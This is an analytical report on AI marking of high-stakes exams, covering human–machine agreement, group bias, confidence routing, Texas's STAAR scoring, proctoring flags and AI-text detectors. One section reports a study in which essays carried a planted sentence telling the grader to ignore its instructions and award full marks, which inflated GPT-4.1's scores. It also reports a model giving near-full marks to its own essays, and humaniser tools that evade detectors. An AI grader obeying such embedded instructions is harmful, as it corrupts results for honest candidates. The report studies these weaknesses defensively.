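| With 3.9 marks added to each | 0.46 | 6.7 |
| Rescaled to match the average and spread of human marks | 0.49 | 7.6 |

Stretching the marks restored their spread, which raised quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), but it also made individual errors larger. An exam board that chose by QWK alone would pick the version with the largest errors.

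### Marks for the wrong qualities

The British study also measured 33 features of the writing, such as length, variety of vocabulary and sentence complexity. Together with the university a student attended, these explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1% in the human marks. Averaging three models removes some noise and so exaggerates the contrast, but the figure for each model alone was between 32% and 36.5%. Sentence complexity predicted the machine marks but had no detectable link with the human ones. If this were only because students with better ideas write more complex sentences, the human marks should have shown the link too.

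In the French study, Wilkens and colleagues found that people had placed some essays at B1, an intermediate level, for their fluency and sentence structure, while the model had placed them at A1 because of their many misspellings. One writer had typed "è" in place of "e" throughout, perhaps because of a faulty keyboard or poor eyesight, but a French reader could follow the text easily. Cases like this are so rare that they hardly affect agreement across 961 essays, so the board has to look for them, for instance by having experts read the essays with the largest gaps between human and machine marks.

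### Differences between groups

An SMD can be near zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If an engine gives half the candidates three marks too many and the other half three too few, its average is exactly right. The 2012 framework therefore called for repeating many of its checks within each group of candidates.

The Ofqual paper recommends that the board first compare the average gap between machine and human marks across groups, then repeat the comparison among candidates of equal true score. A group difference in the first comparison may disappear in the second. For example, an engine that pulls every mark towards 60 will undermark any group whose members mostly score above 60, yet treat equally good candidates alike. Correcting how the engine marks strong essays should then remove the group difference too. If a group difference remains among candidates of equal true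 score, the engine is responding to something about the group's writing that examiners discount.

Johnson and Zhang (2024), whose study Williamson describes, found differences between racial and ethnic groups when GPT-4o scored essays without any examples. The model predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's score. The features that revealed ethnicity also seemed to be connected with the unfair marks, but the researchers could not identify them. The result may not hold for GPT-4o's successors, but it shows that leaving names off essays is not enough to prevent such differences.

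Wilkens and colleagues found no bias by gender, task or the test-taker's everyday language in the 961 carefully marked French essays. But among the 791 essays in the larger collection on which two raters had differed by two levels, everyday language explained up to a fifth of the variation in the size of one model's errors. A board should check borderline and disputed essays separately, because bias that is absent on easy essays may appear on hard ones.

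Automated scores are difficult to check for small groups of candidates. Suppose the gap between machine and human marks has a standard deviation of six marks. With 225 candidates from a group, the board can estimate the average gap to within about 0.8 marks. With 25, the margin grows to about 2.4 marks, which is enough to hide a serious problem near the pass mark. A finding of "no significant difference" from so few candidates means very little, so the board may have to combine several years' essays or keep examiners marking that group's work.

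All of these comparisons depend on the human marks being fair. To test that, the board needs a measure that does not come from the same examiners, such as the multiple-choice part of an exam. If a group does much worse on the essay than its other results would predict, somebody has to read the essays to find out whether the cause is a real difference in writing skill or a bias that the examiners and the engine share.

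### Evidence from another exam

Suppliers often have impressive results from a different test, but the British study shows that these may be a poor guide to how well a system will score yours. The table gives the best QWK that any model or combination of models reached at each university.

| University | Best QWK |
|---|---:|
| Cambridge | 0.62 |
| Nottingham | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.35 |

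All three sets of work were psychology assignments marked on the same percentage scale. GPT was the strongest single model at Cambridge but ranked students' work least accurately at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the mix of strong and weak work explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between those two universities. The rest might come from the assignments, the students' writing, local marking habits or less consistent human marking at one of the universities. The study could not rule out inconsistent marking because each assignment had only one agreed mark.

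The best prompt also differed from model to model. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts, varying how much of the marking criteria they included, what information they gave about the usual spread of marks, and whether the model marked the whole assignment at once or in steps. Including the full marking criteria helped none of the models and made Gemini's marks worse by an average of 1.3 points. Telling the models not to bunch marks in the middle also helped none of them and made Claude less accurate.

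*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between two school years in Estonia. It used essays from a 2024 national trial exam, 781 by pupils in year 9 and 764 by pupils in year 12. Two assessors had marked each essay on nine criteria, for up to 27 points in total. GPT-4.1, using nearly the same criteria, gave scores that were on average 1.7 points too high in year 9 and 4.7 points too high in year 12. Telling it to mark the older pupils more strictly reduced the year 12 error only to 4.3 points.

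In the study by Karjus and colleagues, the language models' total marks fell inside the human range for 46% to 68% of the year 9 essays and 36% to 55% of the year 12 essays, depending on the model. That range was generous, because it ran from the sum of the lower of the two human marks on each criterion to the sum of the higher. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the models can mark these essays about as well as people, "always staying within the human score range". The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers made little attempt to improve their prompts, so a current system might well do better. Simpler statistical models built on grammar-checking software already did better than the language models on punctuation, spelling and formatting.

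A measured level of agreement therefore applies only to the combination of engine, prompt, question and candidates that was tested. Schneider and colleagues (2023), whom Williamson quotes, want fresh checks for every exam, and admit that the human marking this requires cancels much of the saving. The saving that remains depends on the number of candidates. If two examiners each mark 500 of the licensing board's essays on every new question, they need about 170 hours in total, compared with 3,300 to read all 20,000 once. An exam with 600 candidates would save almost nothing.

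### Candidates who write for the machine

Most trials use essays written by people who expected a human reader. Once candidates know that an engine is marking, they and their tutors will look for what it rewards. The 2012 framework warned that researchers had largely ignored this, and that figures gathered under the wrong conditions could misrepresent how well an engine works. If longer sentences earn marks, candidates will write them, and sentence length will become a less reliable sign of the essay quality that the engine used it to predict.

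Language models also brought a cruder kind of cheating, in which the essay contains instructions to the marker. Karjus and colleagues added a sentence to 100 of the year 9 essays telling the grader to ignore its instructions and award full marks. GPT-4.1 gave every essay a higher total, with an average increase of 6.4 points out of 27 and a maximum of 16. The prompt contained no defence against this, so the results are weak evidence of how a protected engine would perform today. An examiner would spot such a sentence at once, but a board with no examiners needs software to search for it, and should hire people to try to get past that software before the exam.

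The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 the marking criteria and asked it to write essays. When GPT-4.1 marked these essays, it gave full marks to 19 out of 20. The human assessors had given full marks only nine times between them across 764 pupils' essays, and never both to the same essay. No person marked GPT-4.1's essays, so nobody knows whether they were excellent or merely suited the marker. The board could check this for its own engine by having examiners also mark a set of AI-written essays.

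### Marking the same essay again

A candidate's mark comes from a single run of the engine, so the board has to know whether another run would give her the same result. Corsi and colleagues marked 165 assignments five times each, with the models set to vary as little as possible. Depending on the model, between 87% and 99% of assignments stayed in the same degree class. The rest changed class even though the work, the prompt and the model stayed the same.

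*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference between being usually right and being consistently right. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average for those five fell to 86%. Small differences between models also grew on this stricter test, where GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon rose from two percentage points to twelve.

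Kelly and colleagues did not test marking. They chose questions that some model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the rates do not carry over to typed essays. The way the errors divide does carry over. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and about half from questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others. Marking an essay five times and averaging the marks would reduce the second kind of error but not the first. To find the first kind, the board has to make small changes that should not matter, such as using a different name for the client or reordering two independent points, and see whether the mark changes.

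### Sole marker or second marker

Before its trial, the licensing board should write down how many wrong passes and wrong fails it will accept, so that it can't adjust the standard to fit the results. It could then have four examiners independently mark 500 essays and use their average as the benchmark, which would take about 330 hours of marking. A fifth examiner should mark the same essays, because the realistic alternative to the engine is a single, inconsistent examiner. If the engine wrongly fails 3% of candidates and the fifth examiner wrongly fails 5%, it would be hard to defend insisting on an examiner for accuracy. But with 500 essays, each rate is uncertain by about two percentage points, so the board would need a larger trial to confirm a gap that small.

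An engine has a reasonable claim to mark alone, where the law allows it, if it does as well as the examiner on these counts and also passes the tests with altered essays, groups, cheating and repeated runs. An engine that matches the examiner's error rates but gives the same mark when someone reverses the advice in an essay lacks that claim. It may still be useful as a second marker, since an examiner reads every essay and a large gap between the two marks is a reason to look again. In a 2024 study that Williamson describes, Casabianca and other ETS researchers similarly judged the evidence too weak for reporting GPT-4's scores alone, but allowed that a programme might combine them with human ratings or those of an older engine.

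Williamson concludes that the evidence does not support AI marking of high-stakes qualifications in general, and that each qualification needs its own case. The studies she draws on mostly tested models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how accurately today's best models can mark. Her demand for evidence specific to each qualification has held up better, since Corsi and colleagues found the same dependence on context in models from 2026. Williamson expects the case to be easiest to make for exams that set similar tasks to similar candidates every year, because the cost of gathering the evidence is then spread over many sittings. The licensing exam is well suited in that respect, provided the board repeats the essential tests whenever the question type or the engine changes.

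## Choosing which scores go to a human marker

In some designs, people mark some of the essays and the engine's marks stand for the rest. Which essays people mark can matter more than how many. In the example below, having people mark the 2,000 essays whose engine marks are least certain prevents about six times as many errors as having them mark 6,000 chosen at random.

### Errors left among the 20,000 essays

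Suppose the licensing board's engine reports how confident it is in each mark. An error here means a wrong result, either a pass that should have been a fail or the reverse. The board's trials give these rates:

| Engine's confidence | Essays | Share wrong | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 14,000 | 2% | 280 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |
| Low | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| All | 20,000 | 6.4% | 1,280 |

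An examiner who cannot see the engine's mark gets 5% of results wrong. If examiners re-mark the 2,000 low-confidence essays and their marks replace the engine's, errors in that group fall from 600 to 100, leaving 780 in total. If they also re-mark the medium-confidence essays, errors in that group fall from 400 to 200, leaving 580 in total. Re-marking the high-confidence essays as well, so that examiners mark everything, would raise errors in that group from 280 to 700 and the total to 1,000.

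If examiners mark a random 2,000 essays, they remove about 128 of the engine's errors but make 100 of their own, leaving about 1,252 errors across all the essays. At ten minutes an essay, reducing the total by one error takes about 40 minutes of marking in the low-confidence group, more than three hours in the medium group and about twelve hours in the random sample.

The flat 5% understates examiners' error rate on the low-confidence essays, because examiners often disagree about the essays that an engine scores with low confidence. Suppose examiners are wrong on 15% of the low-confidence essays, 10% of the medium ones and about 2% of the rest, which still averages 5%. Re-marking the lowest 2,000 then leaves 980 errors, and re-marking the medium group as well doesn't reduce that number. An essay should go to an examiner only if examiners are more accurate than the engine on essays of that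 kind, so the board has to measure both error rates within each group.

The board can also keep the engine's mark as a second opinion. If the examiner and the engine reach the same result, that result stands. If they differ, a second examiner decides. In the low-confidence group, both would be wrong on 30 essays (30% × 5% × 2,000). They would differ on 640, and the second examiner would get 32 of those wrong. That leaves 62 errors, compared with 100 if the first examiner's mark replaced the engine's. The table applies the same arithmetic to the whole exam, with the flat 5%.

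| Design | Examiner hours | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Engine marks everything | 0 | 1,280 |
| Examiners re-mark a random 2,000 | 330 | 1,252 |
| Examiners re-mark the lowest 2,000 | 330 | 780 |
| Examiners re-mark the lowest 6,000 | 1,000 | 580 |
| Same 6,000, but another examiner decides if examiner and engine differ | 1,200 | 390 |
| One examiner marks everything | 3,300 | 1,000 |
| One examiner marks everything, and another decides if the engine differs | 3,700 | 170 |
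| Two examiners mark everything, and a third decides if they differ | 7,000 | 145 |

The designs that compare two marks look so good partly because their figures are calculated as if the markers' errors were unrelated. In practice some of those errors will coincide, so the real figures would be higher.

### What each design catches and misses

When an examiner marks everything and the engine only checks, the engine can catch slips that a tired person makes. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) describes a student who answered a radioactive decay question with Ti (titanium) instead of Tl (thallium). The teaching assistant gave full credit, probably after misreading the handwriting, and the AI gave none. This design saves no marking time, but it fits Ofqual's rule that AI may not be the sole marker. Using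 two human markers, with a third to settle differences, also catches one marker's slips and quirks, at about twice the cost. Neither design catches an error that both markers make.

The board needs people to mark a random sample of essays, even though this will correct very few scores. No other route sends high-confidence essays to people, so only the random sample shows how often the engine gets them wrong. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 1,400 high-confidence essays, with about 28 errors if the 2% error rate from the trial still held. If examiners found 60, the board would know that its trial figures no longer applied. It should therefore finish marking the sample before it releases any results.

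Another design sends human markers the essays that score near the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the engine's marks scatter around the expert average with a standard deviation of 4. An essay the engine marks at 58 then has roughly a 31% chance of deserving 60 or more, while for an essay marked at 52 the chance is about 2%. Reviewing everything from 52 to 68 would therefore cover most of the wrong results that ordinary scatter produces. The board has to review both sides of the pass mark, because if it rereads only the narrow fails, it will miss every narrow pass that should have been a fail.

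This design misses large errors, such as a mark of 35 for an original essay that deserves 70. Confidence routing may catch that essay but can miss a borderline one, since an engine may have high confidence in a mark of 59, give or take two, even though that range includes the pass mark. Its confidence may also be low for an essay that could deserve either 75 or 90, though both marks are passes. For a licensing exam, the most useful confidence figure is therefore the probability that the pass/fail result is wrong, which depends on both the engine's uncertainty and the distance from the pass mark.

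Rereading essays near the pass mark reduces wrong results only modestly. If an examiner's marks vary more than the engine's, as in the earlier example (a standard deviation of 5 against 4), the board does better to average the two marks than to replace the engine's mark with the examiner's. With averaging, a candidate whose essay deserves 58 still has about a 27% chance of passing by luck, compared with 31% on the engine's mark alone. Including a second examiner's mark in the average lowers the chance to about 23%.

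### Calibration and the choice of threshold

An engine is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 90% of the essays for which it reports 90% confidence. A badly calibrated engine can still be useful for routing. If it is right 95% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, and 70% of the time when it reports 90%, its confidence is too high but still puts the essays in the right order. The order is enough to find the 2,000 most doubtful essays, but the board needs calibrated figures to know how many errors will remain among the others.

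The threshold can be a share of essays or a level of risk. Sending examiners the 10% of essays scored with the least confidence makes the workload predictable, but the share stays the same however accurate the engine is that year. Sending them every essay with more than a 5% chance of a wrong result limits the risk, but the workload may double if the new essay question is difficult. The board could use the risk rule and keep extra examiners on call.

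To set the threshold, the board needs held-out essays, meaning marked essays that it did not use to train the engine. It would then:

1. have the engine mark them and record its confidence in each mark;
2. compare each result with the average of several examiners' marks;
3. count the engine's errors, and a single examiner's errors, at each level of confidence;
4. work out the errors and examiner hours that each possible threshold would leave, and choose one; and
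5. test that threshold on a second set of held-out essays.

The last step matters because a threshold chosen for doing well on one set of essays has probably benefited from some luck.

Most of the trial essays are high-confidence ones, because errors among them are rare and a small sample would give only a rough estimate of the error rate. With 500 trial essays, about 350 would be in the high-confidence group, and about seven of those would be scored wrongly. The true error rate could then plausibly be from 0.8% to 4.1%, or about 110 to 580 errors among the 14,000 high-confidence essays. Testing 2,000 high-confidence essays would narrow the range to about 200 to 380 errors.

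### Errors the engine is sure about

When examiners re-mark the 6,000 essays with the lowest confidence, 580 errors remain, and the engine made 280 of them with high confidence. Checking the low-confidence essays more carefully will not find those 280. They can occur because the confidence figure usually comes from the same system that produced the mark. If the engine has learned to give long sentences high marks, a long-winded and wrong essay gets a high mark and high confidence. If the board trains a separate model to predict when the engine will agree with examiners, that model will report high confidence wherever the engine and the examiners share a bias.

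A marker who compares essays with each other may find some wrong scores that the AI gave with high confidence. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) proposes having an AI system compare random groups of marked answers and flag cases where similar reasoning received different marks, but it does not test how many errors this finds.

Routing can also treat groups of candidates unequally even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose 1,000 of the 14,000 high-confidence essays are by people writing in their second language. The engine is wrong on 8.5% of these and on 1.5% of the others. That makes 85 errors plus 195, or 280 in total, so the overall error rate for high-confidence marks is still 2%. Examiners with a 5% error rate would make only 50 errors on the second-language essays, but these essays aren't sent to them because the engine's confidence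 is above the threshold.

The board can find this only by checking the error rate at each confidence level separately for each group. Sending essays to examiners because of who wrote them could itself raise discrimination problems. Retraining the confidence model on more second-language essays is a better remedy, and until that works the board can raise the threshold for everyone. Low confidence may also send a group's essays to examiners so often that its members wait weeks longer than others for a licence. The board can avoid this difference by releasing all results on the same day.

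### Trials on a chemistry exam and a physics olympiad

Cvengros and Kortemeyer tested routing on a final exam at ETH Zurich. The exam had 46 handwritten parts, and teaching assistants had marked all 13,616 answers from the 296 students in the study. The AI was o4-mini, a 2025 model well behind today's best. It gave exactly the same points as the teaching assistants on 64% of answers.

Earlier work had suggested that AI markers were more often too harsh than too generous. One of the filters therefore accepted the AI's mark only if it was at least a certain share of the available points.

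| Credit needed for the AI's mark to stand | Answers accepted | Of these, too few points | Of these, too many points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 24% | 14% |
| Half | 47% | 11% | 25% |
| Full | 27% | 0% | 20% |

The AI cannot give too few points when it gives full marks, because no human mark can be higher, so the 0% is not evidence of accuracy. The AI gave one in five of those answers more points than the teaching assistant had, including a reaction equation with unbalanced electric charges. Cvengros and Kortemeyer recommend that instructors accept full-credit marks even in high-stakes exams. This would suit a university mainly concerned with not depriving students of points, but would suit a licensing board much less, because undeserved points can allow an unsafe practitioner to work and, as Cvengros and Kortemeyer note, students rarely complain about them.

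Another filter estimated how many points a student should get on each part from the student's overall ability and the part's difficulty. It accepted the AI's mark if it differed from this estimate by no more than half the available points. This let 85% of marks stand, but exact agreement among them was still 64%. Because the filter flags marks that are far from the estimate, it sends a weak student's excellent answer to a person. But if the AI wrongly gives that answer zero, the error may go unnoticed because zero is close to the estimate. The method also needs many answers from each candidate, so it would not work for a single-essay exam.

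The simplest filter sent all drawings and graphs to human markers. The AI matched the teaching assistants on 80% of long written answers but only 33% of graphs, and an exam board can divide questions by type in this way before anyone sits the exam. Human marking for the 296 students cost about $2,250, and would have cost an estimated $1,225 if AI had handled half of it. That estimate excludes $1,400 of staff time for scanning the papers, because many departments scan exams anyway. A board that had to pay for scanning would have spent more on it than it saved on marking.

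A stronger and more recent model still made confident errors. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to mark papers from India's physics olympiad and a university exam in quantum mechanics. One examiner had given each official mark and another had checked it. In the second of two rounds of AI marking, the model matched the official mark on 70% of 7,058 question parts and differed from it by more than one point on 7%.

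The model also gave its confidence in each mark, and the marks it gave with high confidence were more accurate. On the theory papers used to choose the national team, the average gap from the official mark was 5.3% of the available points where confidence was high and 27.1% where it was not. Across the theory and experimental papers for that stage, 1,724 of 1,898 parts (91%) had high confidence and no request for human review. A board that accepted all of those marks would have let through 87 that differed from the official mark by more than one point.

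That is only 5% of the accepted parts. But the published percentages imply roughly 150 disagreements of that size among all 1,898 parts, so the flags would have missed more than half of them. Pathak and colleagues conclude that examiners should use confidence to decide what to look at first, and should still check the rest before accepting it. The model was simply reporting its own confidence. A confidence model trained on a board's own marked papers might do better, but the board would have to show that it did.

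The study also shows that AI and official totals can be highly correlated and still disagree about who makes a cut-off. About 350 candidates sit the national theory paper, and 35 to 40 go on to the final selection camp. The AI's top 40 included only 31 of the official top 40, so nine candidates would have lost their places. At the camp, where each candidate sat five papers, the AI's top five matched the official team. The extra papers probably helped, though a match on a single team of five could also be partly luck. The researchers had revised their instructions after studying disagreements on these same papers, so the second round's results may be somewhat better than a new exam would produce.

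### Texas sends a quarter of answers to people

Texas has used confidence routing on a far larger scale. A 2023 redesign added many more written answers to its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), and in December 2023 the state began scoring most of them by computer. The results affect whether a student must take remedial classes and how the state rates each school. The Austin Chronicle reported in May 2026 that the state had taken over four school districts since October because of low scores. It also reported that Texas hired almost 10,000 fewer human scorers in 2024 than in 2023, when it had about 15,000, and saved about $9.8 million.

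The engine scores every answer, and at least a quarter then go to people. The Texas Education Agency's technical report on the spring 2024 reading and writing tests covers 9.69 million answers, of which 28.2% went to human scorers. There were three reasons for sending an answer:

- **Random choice:** about 10% of answers, to monitor the engine and the human scorers.
- **Something unusual:** for example, many words the engine had not seen in training, or a high score for a very short essay.
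- **Low confidence:** the lowest tenth, according to a statistical model that predicts whether the engine's score will match the final human score.

About 16% of answers were flagged as low-confidence, because the supplier retrained the engine on that spring's answers and each version flagged the tenth with the lowest confidence. The retrained engine rescored everything, so the same version scored early and late test takers. Human scorers do not see the engine's score, and their score is final. Two people score each essay, and an expert steps in if they differ by more than one point on either of the two qualities they judge.

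The figures for short answers suggest that the routing chose sensibly.

| Short answers | Two people gave the same score | Engine gave the final human score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The engine did about as well as a second human marker on ordinary answers, but worse on low-confidence ones. The comparison slightly favours the engine, because the agency compared its scores with the final ones, after experts had settled some of the disagreements between human markers. Human markers also agreed with each other less on the low-confidence answers, which supports the suspicion that examiners make errors more often on the essays a board sends them.

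Some answers received zero without any human review, including essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the question or reading passage, and answers mainly in Spanish. Together with blanks and refusals, these made up about 10% of essays. Most of the zeros are probably right, since human scorers also have a code for answers in the wrong language. But the agreement figures exclude these answers, so they cannot show whether the engine identified them correctly. The agency reports that the engine agrees with human scorers about as well for students still learning English as for other groups. It does not report how much of each group's work went to people, or how much received an automatic zero.

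### The dispute over Texas's scores

The number of zeros on written answers jumped with the first computer-scored tests. The agency attributed the low scores to other causes, including the many students retaking the exam. A group of school districts sued in 2024, partly over the scoring engine, and lost in July 2025. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the court accepted expert evidence that automated scoring was valid and reliable. It also observed that when a person changes the engine's score, the change shows that the two disagreed but not which was right.

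Districts meanwhile asked people to rescore many more tests. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, gives these totals for written answers on the spring reading tests:

| Year | Rescoring requests |
|---|---:|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21% of those it reviewed. Computers had given 58% of the raised scores and people 42%. Computers score about three-quarters of all written answers, so human scores were over-represented among these. This doesn't prove that people score less accurately, because they receive the hardest answers. A fair comparison would also require knowing how many of the 64,489 requests involved each kind of score.

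The fact that 21% of reviewed scores rose doesn't show that the scoring is bad either. Scores cannot fall on review, so the figure includes only disagreements in which the reviewer gave a higher score. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and human markers gave essays the same score for ideas only 49% to 59% of the time, though their averages were almost identical. Ordinary disagreement alone would therefore have made a fresh human score higher for perhaps a fifth to a quarter of essays. Districts also choose tests whose scores they expect to rise, since each unsuccessful request costs $50.

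Some of the 2025 results are harder to explain this way. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% of the scores rose, nearly 40% by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Rises that large and common point to a problem with how that year's third-grade answers were first scored. The agency could investigate this by rescoring a random sample of those answers.

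Scoring mistakes near the pass mark affected students immediately. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 tests received higher scores on review, and seven students went from failing to passing English. Some no longer had to take a remedial class. None of the state's three reasons for sending an answer to a human marker depends on how close the student is to passing.

Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports another large correction, in which an annual review raised the scores of about 27,200 students in September 2026. The errors were in short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, which the engine does not score. Confidence routing could not have found these errors because it covers only the answers that the engine marks.

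As of October 2026, Texas still used the engine to score most written answers, and the agency still defended the design. It estimates that scoring everything by hand would need four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The state could answer the court's question about who was right by having several experts independently score a random set of answers, without telling them whether a person or the engine had scored each one first.

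## Acting on cheating flags and on recommendations about people

A board deciding which essay marks to check only has to identify the marks that are probably wrong. Deciding whether to act on a cheating flag or a recommendation to reject an applicant also requires judging whether the action is right, because an accurate prediction can still lead to the wrong action.

### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

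The earlier threshold for voiding a candidate's result is one case of a general rule. Write *p* for the probability that the software's prediction is right, *C* for the cost of acting wrongly and *M* for the cost of wrongly failing to act. (The earlier example used *H* and *C* for these two costs.) Acting is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If *C* is nine times *M*, the bar is 90%. When the decision is whether to offer help, *C* is usually smaller than *M*. If wasting an hour of tutoring is a twentieth as bad as leaving a struggling student without help, a school should offer the hour whenever the chance that the student is struggling exceeds about 5%.

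A recommendation also implies that the action will help, which the rule above takes for granted. If the action prevents only a share *s* of the harm *M*, the bar becomes *C* / (*C* + *s* × *M*). If tutoring helps one struggling student in ten, the school's bar rises from 5% to 33%. If it helps nobody, the bar is 100%, and no prediction could justify offering it.

A supplier's accuracy figures are relevant only to *p*. The testing organisation has to choose the ratio of *C* to *M* itself, and it can learn *s* only by studying what happens to people after it acts.

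### What a flag means when few candidates cheat

Suppose 1% of the licensing board's 20,000 candidates cheat. The monitoring software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of honest candidates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheating | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 396 | 19,404 | 19,800 |
| Total | 576 | 19,424 | 20,000 |

Of the 576 people flagged, 396 are honest, so a flagged person has a 31% chance of having cheated. The software is right about nearly everyone, but honest candidates outnumber cheats by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of honest candidates produces more flags than correctly flagging 90% of cheats.

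A supplier's trial can easily hide this. In a trial where half the people cheat, the same software still flags 90 of every 100 cheats and 2 of every 100 honest people, but 98% of its flags are correct. A reported probability can mislead in the same way. If the software learned from recordings, half of which showed cheating, and nobody adjusted it for an exam where 1% of candidates cheat, a reported probability of 0.83 means a real one of about 5%.

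Suppose the software wrongly flags 6% of the honest members of one group, perhaps because it misreads their movements. If ten of the group's 1,000 members cheat, the software flags nine of them, along with about 59 honest people. A flagged member of this group therefore has a 13% chance of having cheated, but the investigator sees the same message as for any other flag.

Both figures are well below 90%. To get from 31% to 90%, an investigator needs further evidence that is about twenty times as common among flagged cheats as among flagged honest candidates. A second voice dictating answers would probably be strong enough evidence, but often looking away from the screen would not, particularly if that behaviour triggered the flag.

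A weak flag can still justify a mild response. The table below uses invented cost ratios for three things the board might do.

| Response to a flag | *C* compared with *M* | Bar | Flag worth 31% | Flag worth 13% |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Have an investigator watch the recording | One fiftieth | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Ask the candidate to explain | One quarter | 20% | Yes | No |
| Void the result | Nine times | 90% | No | No |

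The board seldom knows which kind of flag it has, so it makes sense to watch the recording before writing to anyone. Watching 576 recordings at half an hour each would take 288 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to read every essay.

### Evidence on remote proctoring

The arithmetic depends on error rates that boards rarely have. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) collects accounts of whom proctoring software flags. Black and Afro-Latina students described shining bright lights on their faces so the software would detect them. One disabled student was ejected from the test while using a zoom function. Another waited while staff sorted out adjustments that nobody had entered into the system. Academics cited in the paper agree that the software is more likely to flag students with darker skin, and it can also flag neurodivergent students who make repetitive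 movements.

A board can learn from these accounts which faults to look for, but not whether its own software wrongly flags 2% of a group or 6%. It can't work that out from real exams either, because it seldom learns who cheated. It could run mock exams in which it asks some volunteers to cheat and others to work honestly, and include plenty of people who use screen magnifiers, take medical breaks or move in unusual ways. It would need a fairly large number of volunteers from each group, because if the software flags 12 of 200 honest volunteers from one group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%.

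The board can prevent some of these errors without statistics. If it loads each candidate's approved adjustments into the software before the exam, the software doesn't have to flag a candidate for using a permitted zoom function.

### Software that detects AI-written text

A candidate at home can also have a language model write the essay. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to check the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that prohibited AI help. In the latest admissions cycle, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that GPTZero classed, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written. It flagged almost none from the three cycles before ChatGPT.

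The best commercial detectors now make few false accusations on ordinary human prose. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that an institution set a "policy cap", such as the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate, before looking for a detector that meets it. Pangram was the only tool tested that met a 0.5% cap without losing accuracy. According to BFI's research brief on the study (2025), open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. A cap is a sensible start, but it doesn't account for how many people cheat. At 0.5%, the board would still wrongly flag 99 of its 19,800 honest candidates.

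Pangram did better in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). It flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts, or 0.02%, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%. It also missed between 26% and 45% of abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field. Suppose 200 of the board's candidates use AI and the detector catches 120 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, it also flags four honest candidates, and 97% of its flags are correct. At 0.11%, it flags 22 honest candidates, and 85% of its flags are correct. Even a test on 5,000 texts is therefore too small to show whether at least 90% of flags would be correct. Polished abstracts are also not much like timed essays.

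Results for one detector say little about another. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tried 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers of English had written before ChatGPT. The false-positive rates ran from 0% to 100%. The researchers also had versions of the same texts that professional editors had corrected. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so these tools were responding partly to style. (One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing.)

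The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers taking an English test (summarised in Topaz and Bahl, 2026, *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*). Isley and colleagues tested a current commercial detector and found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken language tests. The 61% figure should not be quoted against today's best tools, though a board that uses a free detector may still get biased flags.

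Evidence about other groups is thinner. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector from 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap is small, the detector is obsolete and the forum someone posts in is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic, so the finding is mainly a reason to test current detectors.

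A more basic difficulty is that a detector responds to wording, while cheating depends on what the rules allow. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% respectively. They then ran all the AI versions through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detection, and each detector flagged fewer than 4%.

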